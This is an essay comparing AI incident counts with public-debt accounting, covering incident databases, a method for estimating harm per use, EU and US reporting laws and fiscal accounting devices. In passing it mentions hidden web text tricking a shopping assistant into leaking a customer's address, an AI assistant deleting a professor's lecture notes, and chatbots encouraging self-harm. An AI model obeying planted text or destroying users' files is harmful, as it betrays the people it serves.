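# Accumulated AI risk exposure and the limits of per-release incident counts

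## Stocks, flows and what an incident count leaves out

AI incident reporting is the practice of recording events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, such as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, a self-driving car crash, or a fraud that used a cloned voice. Public databases collect these events, and their users compare one year with the next. Developers also publish test results for each new model at release. These figures each cover a single period or release, so they don't measure how much risky AI remains in service afterwards, including AI from earlier releases.

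An accountant would call that remainder a balance. Governments and companies report balances alongside their yearly totals, and the argument for doing the same with AI draws on their experience. Nobody appears to have published a complete account of this kind for AI, but parts of one exist. The shortcomings of incident counts are better documented. Abraham, Chen and colleagues warn in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the number of incidents cannot measure risk on its own, because it also reflects the scale of AI deployment, reporting delays and media attention.

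### A loan, a deficit and a debt

A flow is a quantity measured over a period, such as a year's borrowing, and a stock is a quantity measured at a date, such as total debt. If a household owes $20,000 on New Year's Day, then borrows $5,000 that year, $3,000 the next and $1,000 the year after, and repays nothing, it ends up owing $29,000. Someone who looked only at its yearly borrowing, which fell by four fifths, would think its finances were improving. Borrowing less slows the growth of a debt, but the debt shrinks only when repayments exceed new borrowing.

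A government's deficit is a flow and its debt is a stock, so the debt can grow even while the deficit shrinks. In fiscal year 2025, which ended on September 30, the US deficit fell by $41 billion to about $1.78 trillion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). Over the same twelve months, federal debt held by the public rose from 97.4% to 99.8% of the country's yearly output. Similarly, the deficit fell from $3.1 trillion in 2020 to $1.4 trillion in 2022, but the government still had to finance that $1.4 trillion. The deficit and the debt can also rise together. In fiscal 2026 the deficit went back up to $1.99 trillion, with total debt above $40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026).

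The stock matters even when the flow is falling, partly because a stock produces flows of its own. US interest costs rose by $79 billion in 2025, mostly because the debt was larger than the year before, according to the CBO. Something similar could happen with AI. A system from an old release that is still in service can keep causing incidents for years, and each one counts toward the year it happens, whichever release it came from.

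### When a cost enters the books

Cash recording enters a cost when money changes hands, so moving a payment date can change a year's deficit even when the government owes the same people the same amounts. October 1, 2023, the first day of the US government's 2024 fiscal year, fell on a weekend, so the government made $72 billion of payments slightly early, in fiscal year 2023. The CBO estimates that without that shift, the 2025 deficit would have been 6% smaller than the 2024 deficit instead of 2% smaller.

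The accrual method records a cost when the obligation arises, even if payment is decades away. For each year a federal employee works, for example, the government owes a little more in retirement benefits. The U.S. Treasury's *The Government's Financial Position and Condition* reports a mainly cash-based deficit of $1.8 trillion for 2025 and a mainly accrual-based net operating cost of $2.1 trillion. Most of the gap came from a $439 billion rise in the benefits the government owes to its employees and to veterans, which had no effect on that year's deficit. Irwin (2012), in *Disappearing Deficits*, advised watching several such indicators at once, since a problem pushed out of one figure tends to turn up in another.

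An incident count works like cash recording because it adds an entry only after harm or a near miss has happened. An accrual version would add an entry earlier, when someone puts a flawed system into service. The International Monetary Fund's handbook *Public Sector Debt Statistics* (2011) recommends accrual for public debt because it ties the record to the event that created the cost.

Accrual requires somebody to decide what belongs in the account. That rule, the recognition boundary, can matter more than any number in the account. The U.S. Treasury reports $47.8 trillion of federal liabilities. It also projects that Social Security, Medicare and similar programmes will cost $88.4 trillion more than their revenues over 75 years, in present-value terms. That sum is nearly twice the reported liabilities, but federal accounting rules do not class it as a liability.

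When a government guarantees a company's bank loan, it promises to repay the loan if the company cannot. It spends nothing at first and may never spend anything, but if the company stops paying, the lender calls the guarantee and the government takes on the loan, as VoxEU's *Two hundred budget surprises* explains. The guarantee is a contingent liability, an obligation that falls due only if an uncertain event happens. The formal definition in *Contingencies and Guarantees* (2026), from IPSASB, the board that sets international accounting standards for governments, also requires that the possible obligation come from past events and that the events confirming it be at least partly outside the government's control.

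A government guarantee that nobody has called is probably the closest equivalent in public finance to a flawed AI system that has not yet failed. The guarantee does not appear in cash accounts until the government pays out, which is why the IMF (1999) described such promises as a hidden subsidy. Under separate IMF guidance, accrual accounts should include the expected cost when the government grants the guarantee. That guidance concedes that guarantees are hard to value, but notes that Chile's government valued the ones for its highway concessions. The debt handbook is more cautious, keeping most one-off guarantees out of the guarantor's debt until someone calls them and suggesting that they be listed next to the total as a memorandum item.

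### The balance identity

Stocks and flows fit together through simple arithmetic:

closing balance = opening balance + additions − retirements ± revaluations

The IMF handbook writes this as S₀ + T₁ + OEF₁ = S₁. S₀ and S₁ are the stock at the start and end of the period, T₁ is the net value of transactions, and OEF₁ is "other economic flows", or changes that happen without a transaction. For example, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Statement of Stocks and Flows* shows that the Commonwealth government held A$2,094 million in cash and deposits on July 1, 2013. Over the year, transactions increased this by A$1,769 million and revaluations reduced it by A$19 million, so the closing figure was A$3,844 million.

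Revaluations are the least intuitive term. If a country owes money in dollars and its own currency falls, its debt grows in local terms even though it has borrowed nothing more. The AI equivalent would be a researcher discovering that a flaw thought to be minor lets an attacker take over the whole system. The existing installations are then riskier than they looked, although nobody has installed anything new. If the balance is a simple count, the discovery changes it only when it adds systems that nobody had listed before. Statisticians often calculate revaluations as the remainder after accounting for the other terms. The handbook accepts this only where those terms are complete and accurate, because otherwise the remainder also includes their errors and omissions.

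In an invented example, an AI developer starts with no vulnerable integrations and makes three releases. After each release, customers build the model into 40 more products or internal systems in a way that carries a known weakness, and they retire 10 such integrations.

| Release | Incidents | Integrations added | Integrations retired | Closing balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
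| 2 | 9 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 6 | 40 | 10 | 90 |

Incidents halve while the balance triples. Both columns are correct, and a press release could honestly quote either.

Incidents per open integration fell from 0.4 at the end of the first period to about 0.07 at the end of the third. Customers may have learned to work around the weakness, in which case the falling count is good news and the growing balance is mostly harmless. Or attackers may not have got round to exploiting it yet. The table is consistent with both explanations, and in either case the fall from 12 to 6 incidents is not evidence that the weakness is going away. Halving additions to 20 per release would still leave the balance growing, since retirements would be only 10.

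The total of 27 incidents does not measure current exposure. It counts past events, even though it grows from release to release as a stock might. A customer may have fixed the system behind an incident the next day, and most of the 90 open integrations may never have had an incident.

An incident rate divides harmful events by a measure of use, such as crashes per million miles. This improves on a raw count, which according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) mixes up how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI and how often a given amount of use does harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases that depend on media coverage also miss unreported incidents. But use is itself a flow, so the rate is one flow divided by another and does not measure accumulated exposure, which is a stock. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026)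 found that AI use was growing substantially faster than incidents, but cautioned that the falling ratio of incidents to use does not show the absolute level of risk or how losses are distributed.

### What an AI balance would hold

For AI, the exposure stock is everything in use at a given date through which AI could cause harm, whether or not harm has occurred. Flawed integrations like those in the table are one possible entry. A fuller account might have three kinds of entry.

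A deployed dependency is a service's or organisation's reliance on an AI model or supplier to function. For example, a dental practice might use an AI receptionist to answer the phone and keep the diary. If the supplier has an outage, nobody can book, however good the model is.

An unpatched capability is a harmful ability or known weakness of a released system that lacks an effective safeguard in some of the places where the system runs. For example, hidden text on a web page might trick a shopping assistant into giving away a customer's address. If the supplier fixes this in the spring but some shops still run the winter version, the capability remains unpatched. Similarly, faulty cars stay on the road after a recall because some owners never bring them in for repair. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, cannot recall the copies, so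 retiring them depends on the people who downloaded them.

An entrenched integration is a use of AI that would be slow or costly to remove. Suppose a town council has handled housing applications with an AI system for three years, and the clerks who knew the old procedure have left. If the council cancelled the contract tomorrow, it would be unable to process applications the day after.

These categories overlap, so simply adding them up can count the same system more than once. The council depends on its system and is also stuck with it, so that system would be counted three times if its software also had an unfixed flaw. It seems better to keep three separate balances, or to list each system once and record which categories apply. The categories are still worth separating because they require different remedies. A backup supplier removes a dependency and an update closes a flaw, while undoing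 an entrenched integration may mean hiring and retraining people. The dental practice could perhaps switch receptionists within a week, in which case it has a dependency but no entrenchment.

### From a count to a risk

Even a perfect count of exposures would not be a measure of risk. The expected harm over a year is a sum across all the exposures:

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

where p is the probability that a particular exposure causes harm that year and s is how severe the harm would be. Suppose each of the 90 integrations in the table has a 1% chance of causing $10,000 of damage. Expected harm is then $9,000 a year. Add a single integration at a water utility, with a 0.1% chance of causing $100 million of damage, and expected harm jumps to $109,000. The balance has gone from 90 to 91. The OECD makes the same observation about governments' contingent liabilities, where a tiny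 probability can carry a large expected cost if the impact is big enough.

Expected harm is an average, so it doesn't show whether losses arrive one by one or all at once. If the 90 integrations fail independently, at least one fails in about six years out of ten, and the chance of ten or more failing in the same year is below one in ten million. If instead all 90 run on the same model and fail only when it does, again with a 1% chance per year, expected harm is still $9,000. But on average, 99 years out of 100 pass without an incident, and the remaining year brings $900,000 of damage.

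This can make incident counts misleading. Under the shared cause, there is a 90% chance that a decade passes without an incident, so the arrangement with by far the worst bad year will usually have the cleaner record too. The OECD warns of "disaster myopia", people's tendency to misjudge rare but severe events, and adds that long periods of calm encourage it. A balance that recorded which systems share a model or a supplier would show the clustering in advance. It would not provide the probabilities, and nobody has good estimates of those for most AI systems.

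### Where the comparison with debt is weakest

Debts can be added together because they are all measured in dollars. A total of AI integrations is of little use because it counts one at a hospital the same as one at a greeting-card shop. Converting integrations into expected dollars of harm would require the missing probabilities. Even a common unit does not guarantee a reliable total. The US government's accrual accounts are entirely in dollars, but according to the U.S. Treasury, Congress's audit office has declined to give an opinion on them for 28 years because of weak financial controls and other limits on its work.

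Debt also has a creditor. In the IMF handbook, the test for whether a liability is debt is whether a creditor has a claim on the debtor, and both should record it on the same day. This gives every debt a second record, kept by someone with a strong interest in its accuracy. Latent AI risk usually has no such record, so there would be no lender to contradict a developer that understated it. The people a flawed system might harm often do not know that it exists, and after the harm it may be unclear whether anyone owes them anything.

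Debt doesn't need a known due date. A bank must repay a demand deposit whenever the customer asks, and a life insurer pays at a time nobody can predict. The handbook counts both as debt because payment is required. Latent AI risk carries no such requirement, since an integration may run with a known weakness for ten years and then be switched off without having hurt anyone. Under the handbook's rules, it would therefore stay out of the debt total and appear, at most, with the guarantees in the memorandum items.

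A balance of exposures is a gross figure, because it doesn't subtract the benefits of the systems it covers. Statisticians calculate net government debt by subtracting certain financial assets from what a government owes, since some borrowing pays for things that earn money. AI systems are in service because somebody finds them useful, and some replace a more dangerous process. A hospital that replaced an error-prone manual check with a better but imperfect AI one would add an entry to the balance while making its patients safer.

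## AI incident databases and the missing measure of use

The two best-known public collections of AI incidents start from news reports. People submit articles to the AI Incident Database and editors sort them, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor does similar work mostly with software. Neither measures how much people use the AI systems involved, so neither is enough on its own to calculate an incident rate.

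### How a news report becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database keeps reports separate from incidents. A report is one source document, such as an article or a court filing. An incident is the editors' short summary of an event, with all the reports about it attached. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, editors add the regulator's notice to the existing entry. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped to cause it, harm or a near miss, and adequate evidence. To test causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

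Near misses qualify as incidents only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. If a weakness has not yet led to an event, editors file it as an "issue" instead of an incident.

The AI Incident Database has grown quickly. In 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, reported more than 750 incidents. By 2026 the database held 1,460, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Mengesha and colleagues, which also found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors submit articles they come across, so the count depends partly on what a fairly small group happens to read.

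The OECD's software searches more widely. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each AI-related group an incident if harm occurred, a hazard if harm could plausibly follow, or unrelated. Another model compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones and merges any that match. The software adds articles to an entry for only four days, and later ones are likely to become a separate event. A lawsuit filed months after an accident could therefore count as a second incident, whereas the AI Incident Database would add it to the first.

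The OECD's *AIM* page listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. Two recent entries each added one to that total. In the first, an AI assistant deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered. The second was a German official's forecast that the country could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years.

Hazard entries are a little like accruals because they can appear before anyone is hurt, but adding them up would not give the total outstanding risk. The entries come from news stories, so they leave out dangers that no journalist wrote about. The OECD's published method also has no step for removing an entry once someone has fixed the problem.

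### What moves a count

The three things that a raw incident count mixes together can be written as a product:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose use of a chatbot triples in a year, each conversation becomes half as likely to do harm, and journalists become twice as likely to report the harm that occurs. The number of reported incidents triples (3 × ½ × 2), although the chatbot has become safer to use.

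The share of AI harms recorded in public databases can be very small. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it, and pass that record to someone who reports it. The people who run the database then have to find the report and judge it within scope. If half of the remaining cases passed each of these six stages, the database would hold one harm in 64. Some kinds of harm are also more likely to be recorded than others. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a shocking chatbot reply in the United States is likely to be included, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably won't be.

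A company's incident count can jump overnight because database editors merged two names for it. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers about this and against using incident counts to compare safety without a defensible measure of use. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) treats the monitor's data as evidence of shifting media coverage. The OECD notes that incidents have been getting more media attention but make up a shrinking share of all AI news.

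An incident rate would account for how much AI is used, but for most kinds of AI nobody has settled what a unit of use is. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, describes three candidates for health care. The narrowest is the model output, meaning every prediction or risk score, including those no doctor sees. A broader one is the AI-assisted decision, in which a system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The broadest is any patient encounter during which an AI system was running.

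The injury rate depends heavily on how use is measured. A hospital group that recorded 20 injuries involving AI in a year with 100,000 encounters involving AI, 400,000 assisted decisions and 20 million outputs would have one injury per 5,000 encounters, per 20,000 decisions or per million outputs. If the group then installed a tool that produced another 20 million background scores and injuries stayed the same, the per-output rate would halve without making any patient safer.

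Santoro does not favor any one candidate, but the assisted decision looks the most useful because that is where AI can change a patient's care. Most hospital record systems do not log it, though better software could. Even a well-measured rate would not show that AI caused the injuries, since some patients would have been harmed anyway. Showing causation requires a comparison with care given without AI.

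### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues offer a procedure for working with the poor data available. An analyst first writes a monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harmful event to count, and the period to cover. For driverless cars, the question is how many incidents causing injury or property damage occur per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year.

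Next, the analyst estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods. Exposure here means opportunities for harm during a period, such as miles driven, so it is a flow and not the exposure stock. The evidence falls into four tiers:

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Mandatory crash reports |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | Surveys, web traffic and company statements |
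| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | A panel, where no usable figures exist |
| 4 | Abstain | Experts disagree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

The result takes the confidence level of the weaker of the two estimates. Declining to give an estimate is also a finding, because it shows that public evidence cannot support even a rough figure.

The analyst then compares growth rates. If harm grew faster than exposure, harm per use went up. Combining that trend with the trend in exposure gives four trajectories:

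| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

These labels describe only direction. Total harm can grow under "Mitigating" if use rises faster than each use becomes safer. But comparing two periods cancels out a steady bias. If a source misses nine tenths of cases in both years, the ratio between the years is still right.

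A simulation carries the uncertainty through to the result. The analyst gives each of the four estimates, H₁ and H₂ for harm and E₁ and E₂ for exposure, an uncertainty factor u. A factor of 2 means that the true value lies between half and double the estimate with 95% probability. The computer repeatedly draws random values from log-normal distributions, whose spread on the logarithmic scale is ln(u) ÷ 1.96, and calculates two changes for each draw:

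change in exposure = ln(E₂ ÷ E₁)

change in harm per use = ln(H₂ ÷ H₁) − ln(E₂ ÷ E₁)

The signs of the two changes place the draw in one of the four trajectories, unless either change is within 0.05 of zero (roughly a 5% rise or fall), in which case the draw is unclassifiable. A final adjustment deals with trends that are almost as likely to be up as down. For each change, the computer takes the gap between the share of draws showing a rise and the share showing a fall. It multiplies the two gaps to get the total weight the four trajectories can share, and assigns the rest to "Unclassifiable".

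### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked example covers conversations in 2024 and 2025 in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues asked in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

The analysis began with the databases, which can supply a lower bound. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024, both individual suicides, giving a harm count of two. For 2025 it found 12 entries, with a harm count between 10,014 and 110,025. The harm count rose far more than the number of entries because one entry can cover many people. The model estimated a range for each entry and then added the ranges.

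Six of the 12 entries were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three reported safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful replies. The other three were broad accounts. One was a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. The remaining two, which produced almost the whole increase, were a statement by OpenAI on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and an assessment of chatbot personas that appeared designed to promote harms including self-harm. OpenAI's statement is a poor basis for counting harmful replies because it was about users in distress, most of whom may have received a good reply.

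The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and broad accounts, the remaining matches described one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025.

They estimated the true totals from company figures. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. From ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic and the proportion of its users who are American, they estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from 34 million to 243 million. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share throughout gave 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

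OpenAI had also published test results on how its models handle difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers used these results to estimate that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These rates imply about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
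| Harm count, AI Incident Database | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 10 times |
| Harm count, OECD monitor after cleaning | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

Harm grew 1.7-fold and exposure threefold, so harm per conversation fell to a little over half its 2024 level. (The paper inverts this division, printing it as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is about right.) The case is therefore classified as "Mitigating", with medium confidence. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the simulation gave that label a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "Escalating". Most of the "Unclassifiable" weight comes from the final adjustment. Before that adjustment, the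 weights from the same inputs were roughly 82% for "Mitigating" and 14% for "Escalating".

The improvement depends heavily on one company's tests. The number of harmful conversations is the number of relevant conversations multiplied by the share of bad replies, so dividing harmful conversations by relevant ones mostly cancels any error in the conversation count. The improvement therefore comes mainly from the fall in bad replies, from 60% to an average of about 33%. OpenAI measured this fall on conversations chosen to be challenging, and the researchers applied it to every chatbot, including the character services popular with teenagers. The simulation doesn't capture the cancellation because it draws harm and exposure as if they were unrelated.

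Even so, the estimate is far more informative than the raw entries. If the estimates are even roughly right, chatbots became safer per conversation while the number of harmful conversations grew by 1.6 million. Someone who saw only the database count would conclude that chatbots had become thousands of times more dangerous.

The procedure gives more certain answers when the data are better. US regulators recorded 537 driverless-car crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, and the procedure gave "Mitigating" a weight of 91%. The mileage is less certain than the crash count because the 2025 figure is extrapolated from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator.

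The researchers abstained on AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams. Police forces do not systematically report how often they search for a face, and attackers do not report their attempts at all. A measure of use would be especially valuable in these areas, but a company statement is unlikely to supply one.

### Checking the database against compulsory reports

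Driverless cars also make it possible to test how well news-based data match reality. California law requires companies testing them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with 75 driverless-car incidents from the AI Incident Database.

They sorted each month into one of six phases, borrowed from the way health agencies describe epidemics. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence", through rare incidents and rapid expansion, to a steady, uncontrolled high level, and then to two phases in which safeguards are working. They classified the database and the compulsory reports separately and checked how often the two agreed.

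Over 85 overlapping months the phases matched 15.3% of the time. Some matches would occur by luck, so the researchers used Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts them. It starts from how often each source uses each label and works out how many matches would arise if the labels were assigned at random with those frequencies. Here the answer was 9.7%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that was possible:

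κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance, so 0.062 is close to worthless.

Gaps in news coverage explain much of this disagreement. The database had no incident in 54% of the months, while the compulsory record never fell into the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, so the two could not agree in those months. In the remaining 39 months they matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. The database therefore does a little better in months when it contains incidents, but not well enough to rely on.

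Late reporting is a less convincing explanation for the mismatch between the database and the compulsory reports, although the average delay was 170 days. Shifting one series against the other by up to six months produced no statistically significant correlation. The pattern of compulsory reports also changed in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023, with no corresponding changes in the database.

From late 2020 to late 2024, the database's monthly incident count was flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues infer that growing use, not worsening safety, explains the incidents. That may well be true, but the fall was not statistically significant. If the rate were not changing, a trend at least that strong would still appear by chance more than a quarter of the time.

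They argue that experts can still get useful answers from the database by combining its reports with their own knowledge of the industry. They used this method themselves to identify Waymo's first incident in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. The method is plausible, but a fair test would need readers who had not already seen the official data.

No one reports anything like mileage for deepfakes, so a substitute measure had to be invented. The "depreciated installed base" counts the stars, or bookmarks, that users have given eight popular deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving each star's weight every 24 months. It roughly estimates the stock of software in use, treating new stars as additions and their ageing as retirements. But people can star a program without running it, and a downloaded copy does not stop working after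 two years.

### What the law requires companies to report

Compulsory reporting of AI incidents outside transport is recent and narrow. The EU AI Act requires companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" systems, such as AI used to screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

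The two duties run on different timetables. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In April 2026, Santoro expected the Act's incident reporting provisions to take effect that August. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, then came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for high-risk systems built into products to August 2, 2028.

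It is not entirely clear whether the postponement covers incident reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, but the reporting duty is in Article 73, outside that chapter. The law firm Pinsent Masons, describing the provisional deal, listed incident reporting among the delayed rules. That is probably right in practice, because the postponed sections include the one that defines a high-risk system, and until that section applies, Article 73 would cover few systems.

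Reports under the Act should eventually contain more information than news articles do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), under the Omnibus the AI Office will be the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and will receive serious incident reports. But no authority has a mandate to combine the reports or publish them.

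California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only developers of the most advanced models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Mayer Brown, 2025). Such incidents include a catastrophic risk coming to pass and a loss of control that kills or injures someone, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, developers must report the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved their internal use of the model, but they don't have to report how widely people use the model.

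The public will see little of these reports because the bill text published by Sidley exempts them from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will issue anonymised annual summaries, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, applies to only a handful of frontier developers and covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. It does not require reports to be public. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific reporting rules as of May 2026. Australia may be next. In November its prime minister announced an AI regulator that would require rapid incident reports, according to an entry in the OECD monitor.

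### Weaknesses that have not yet caused harm

If these laws worked perfectly and every company also published how much people used its systems, regulators could calculate a reliable incident rate for each system. If a chatbot completed a million conversations without an incident, they could use a standard statistical rule to conclude with 95% confidence that its true rate was below about three per million.

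That reassurance applies only to conversations like the million already observed. A particular string of text might make the chatbot reveal other customers' records, but if nobody has tried it yet, the flaw has caused no incidents and the incident rate is the same as it would be without it. A researcher who discovered the flaw and published a demonstration would normally add an "issue" to the AI Incident Database, because its editors presume that demonstrations without harm or a credible near miss are not incidents.

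California does require some reporting on harm that has not happened. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. These summaries are confidential and do not cover customers who have built a model into their own products. If the flawed chatbot's developer signed up a thousand more companies before anyone tried the string of text, its incident rate would still be zero.

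## Government debts that yearly deficits did not show

A government can report small deficits while taking on obligations that its accounting rules leave out. Its position is like that of the developer whose flawed chatbot has caused no incidents yet. *Accounting Devices and Fiscal Illusions* (Irwin, 2012) lists examples of accounting devices from Greece, Hungary, Portugal, Argentina and the United States. These devices make the reported deficit or debt smaller without spending cuts or tax increases. Governments are most tempted to use them when they have a numerical target to meet. Countries that wanted to adopt the euro in the 1990s, for example, had to bring their deficits down to 3% of GDP.

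### Greece's swaps, a pension scheme and a hospital

Greece used currency swaps to hide growing debt between 2001 and 2007. In a currency swap, two parties exchange payments in different currencies. A government that has borrowed in dollars might use one to fix its repayments in euros. A swap at the market exchange rate leaves the size of the debt unchanged, but some of Greece's swaps used out-of-date rates that made its foreign debt look smaller.

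Suppose a government owes $900 million when a euro buys $0.90, so the debt is worth €1,000 million. A bank agrees to a swap at an old rate of one dollar to the euro, and the government now records a debt of €900 million. The bank has given up €100 million, which the government repays with interest over the following years through a second contract on terms that favour the bank. In effect the government has taken out a loan, but European rules at the time did not clearly require it to report one.

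The sums in Greece's case were modest. Goldman Sachs, the bank that arranged the best-known swaps, said in 2010 that the swaps had reduced Greece's reported debt by about €2.4 billion, from 105.3% to 103.7% of GDP. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, changed its guidance in 2008 to require governments to record the loan component of such swaps.

Hungary and Argentina took on long-term pension obligations in exchange for money up front. Suppose a company hands the government its staff pension scheme, which holds €5 billion of investments and has promised pensions worth €6 billion. Irwin explains that the government can treat the investments as revenue, so that year's deficit falls by €5 billion. If its accounting rules do not treat the promised pensions as a liability, nothing offsets the gain, even though the deal has left taxpayers €1 billion worse off. The cost appears in later deficits,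 as the company's former staff collect their pensions. International statistical standards prevent this by requiring the government to record a matching pension liability in the same year. *Stock-Flow Adjustments, Government's Integrated Balance Sheet and Fiscal Transparency* (Seiferling, 2013) reports that the European accounting rules of 1995 did not require one.

In a public-private partnership, a company builds and maintains something for the government, which pays for it over 20 or 30 years. Portugal used such contracts to put off recording its investment spending. If a government builds a €500 million hospital itself, the whole cost enters the deficit during construction. Under a partnership, it might pay nothing until the hospital opens and then €45 million a year for 25 years. The total of €1,125 million covers the building, its upkeep and the company's financing costs. This makes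 the early deficits smaller and the later ones larger. The contract may still be good value if the company builds faster or maintains the hospital better, but the accounts should show all 25 years of payments.

| Device | Entry recorded | Entry left out |
|---|---|---|
| Currency swap at an old rate | Foreign debt of €900 million | €100 million owed to the bank |
| Pension takeover | Revenue of €5 billion | Pension promises worth €6 billion |
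| Public-private partnership | €45 million a year once the hospital opens | The obligation to keep paying for 25 years |

### Why new rules invite new devices

Accountants "recognise" an asset or liability when they enter it in the accounts. *Some Algebra of Fiscal Transparency* (Irwin, 2012) analyses every accounting device as a transaction involving an asset or liability that the accounts do not recognise. Accounting systems differ in which assets and liabilities they recognise, so each is open to different devices.

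*IMF Warns of Fiscal Gimmickry*, by the US budget watchdog CRFB, sorts Irwin's examples into five types. Hidden borrowing, such as the pension takeover, brings in money now and costs money later. Disinvestment gives up future revenue for cash today, as when a government sells an asset that earns fees. Governments can also defer spending, such as by postponing road repairs, or forgo an investment by letting a company pay for a new road and keep some of the tolls. Finally, they can make part of the government "disappear" by moving debts to bodies outside the official accounts. Greece kept many publicly owned bodies off its budget. Before 2008 the US budget left out the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, although people commonly assumed that the government backed them.

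Some of these devices stop working when accounts include more kinds of assets and liabilities. In 2010 Arizona sold many of its state buildings to cover its deficit and rented them back. Cash accounts count the money from such a sale as income. Accounts that record buildings as assets treat the sale as an exchange of a building for money, so the state's finances look better only if the building sells for more than its recorded value.

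But when buildings count as assets, accountants spread the cost of improving one over the building's life instead of counting it all as an expense that year. A government can then make its yearly result look better by classing ordinary repairs as improvements, which would make no difference under cash accounting.

Irwin concludes that revealing every accounting device would require extended accounts that record all future cash flows as assets or liabilities. Governments could then no longer exploit what the accounts leave out, but the accounts would consist largely of forecasts, and governments' record of estimating long-range costs is not reassuring.

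### Checking the deficit against the debt

One simple test needs only two published figures:

stock-flow adjustment = change in debt − deficit

If a government finances its deficit by borrowing and does nothing else, the adjustment is zero. If its debt instead rises from €200 billion to €215 billion in a year with a reported deficit of €6 billion, the adjustment is €9 billion, and an analyst would want to know what accounts for it.

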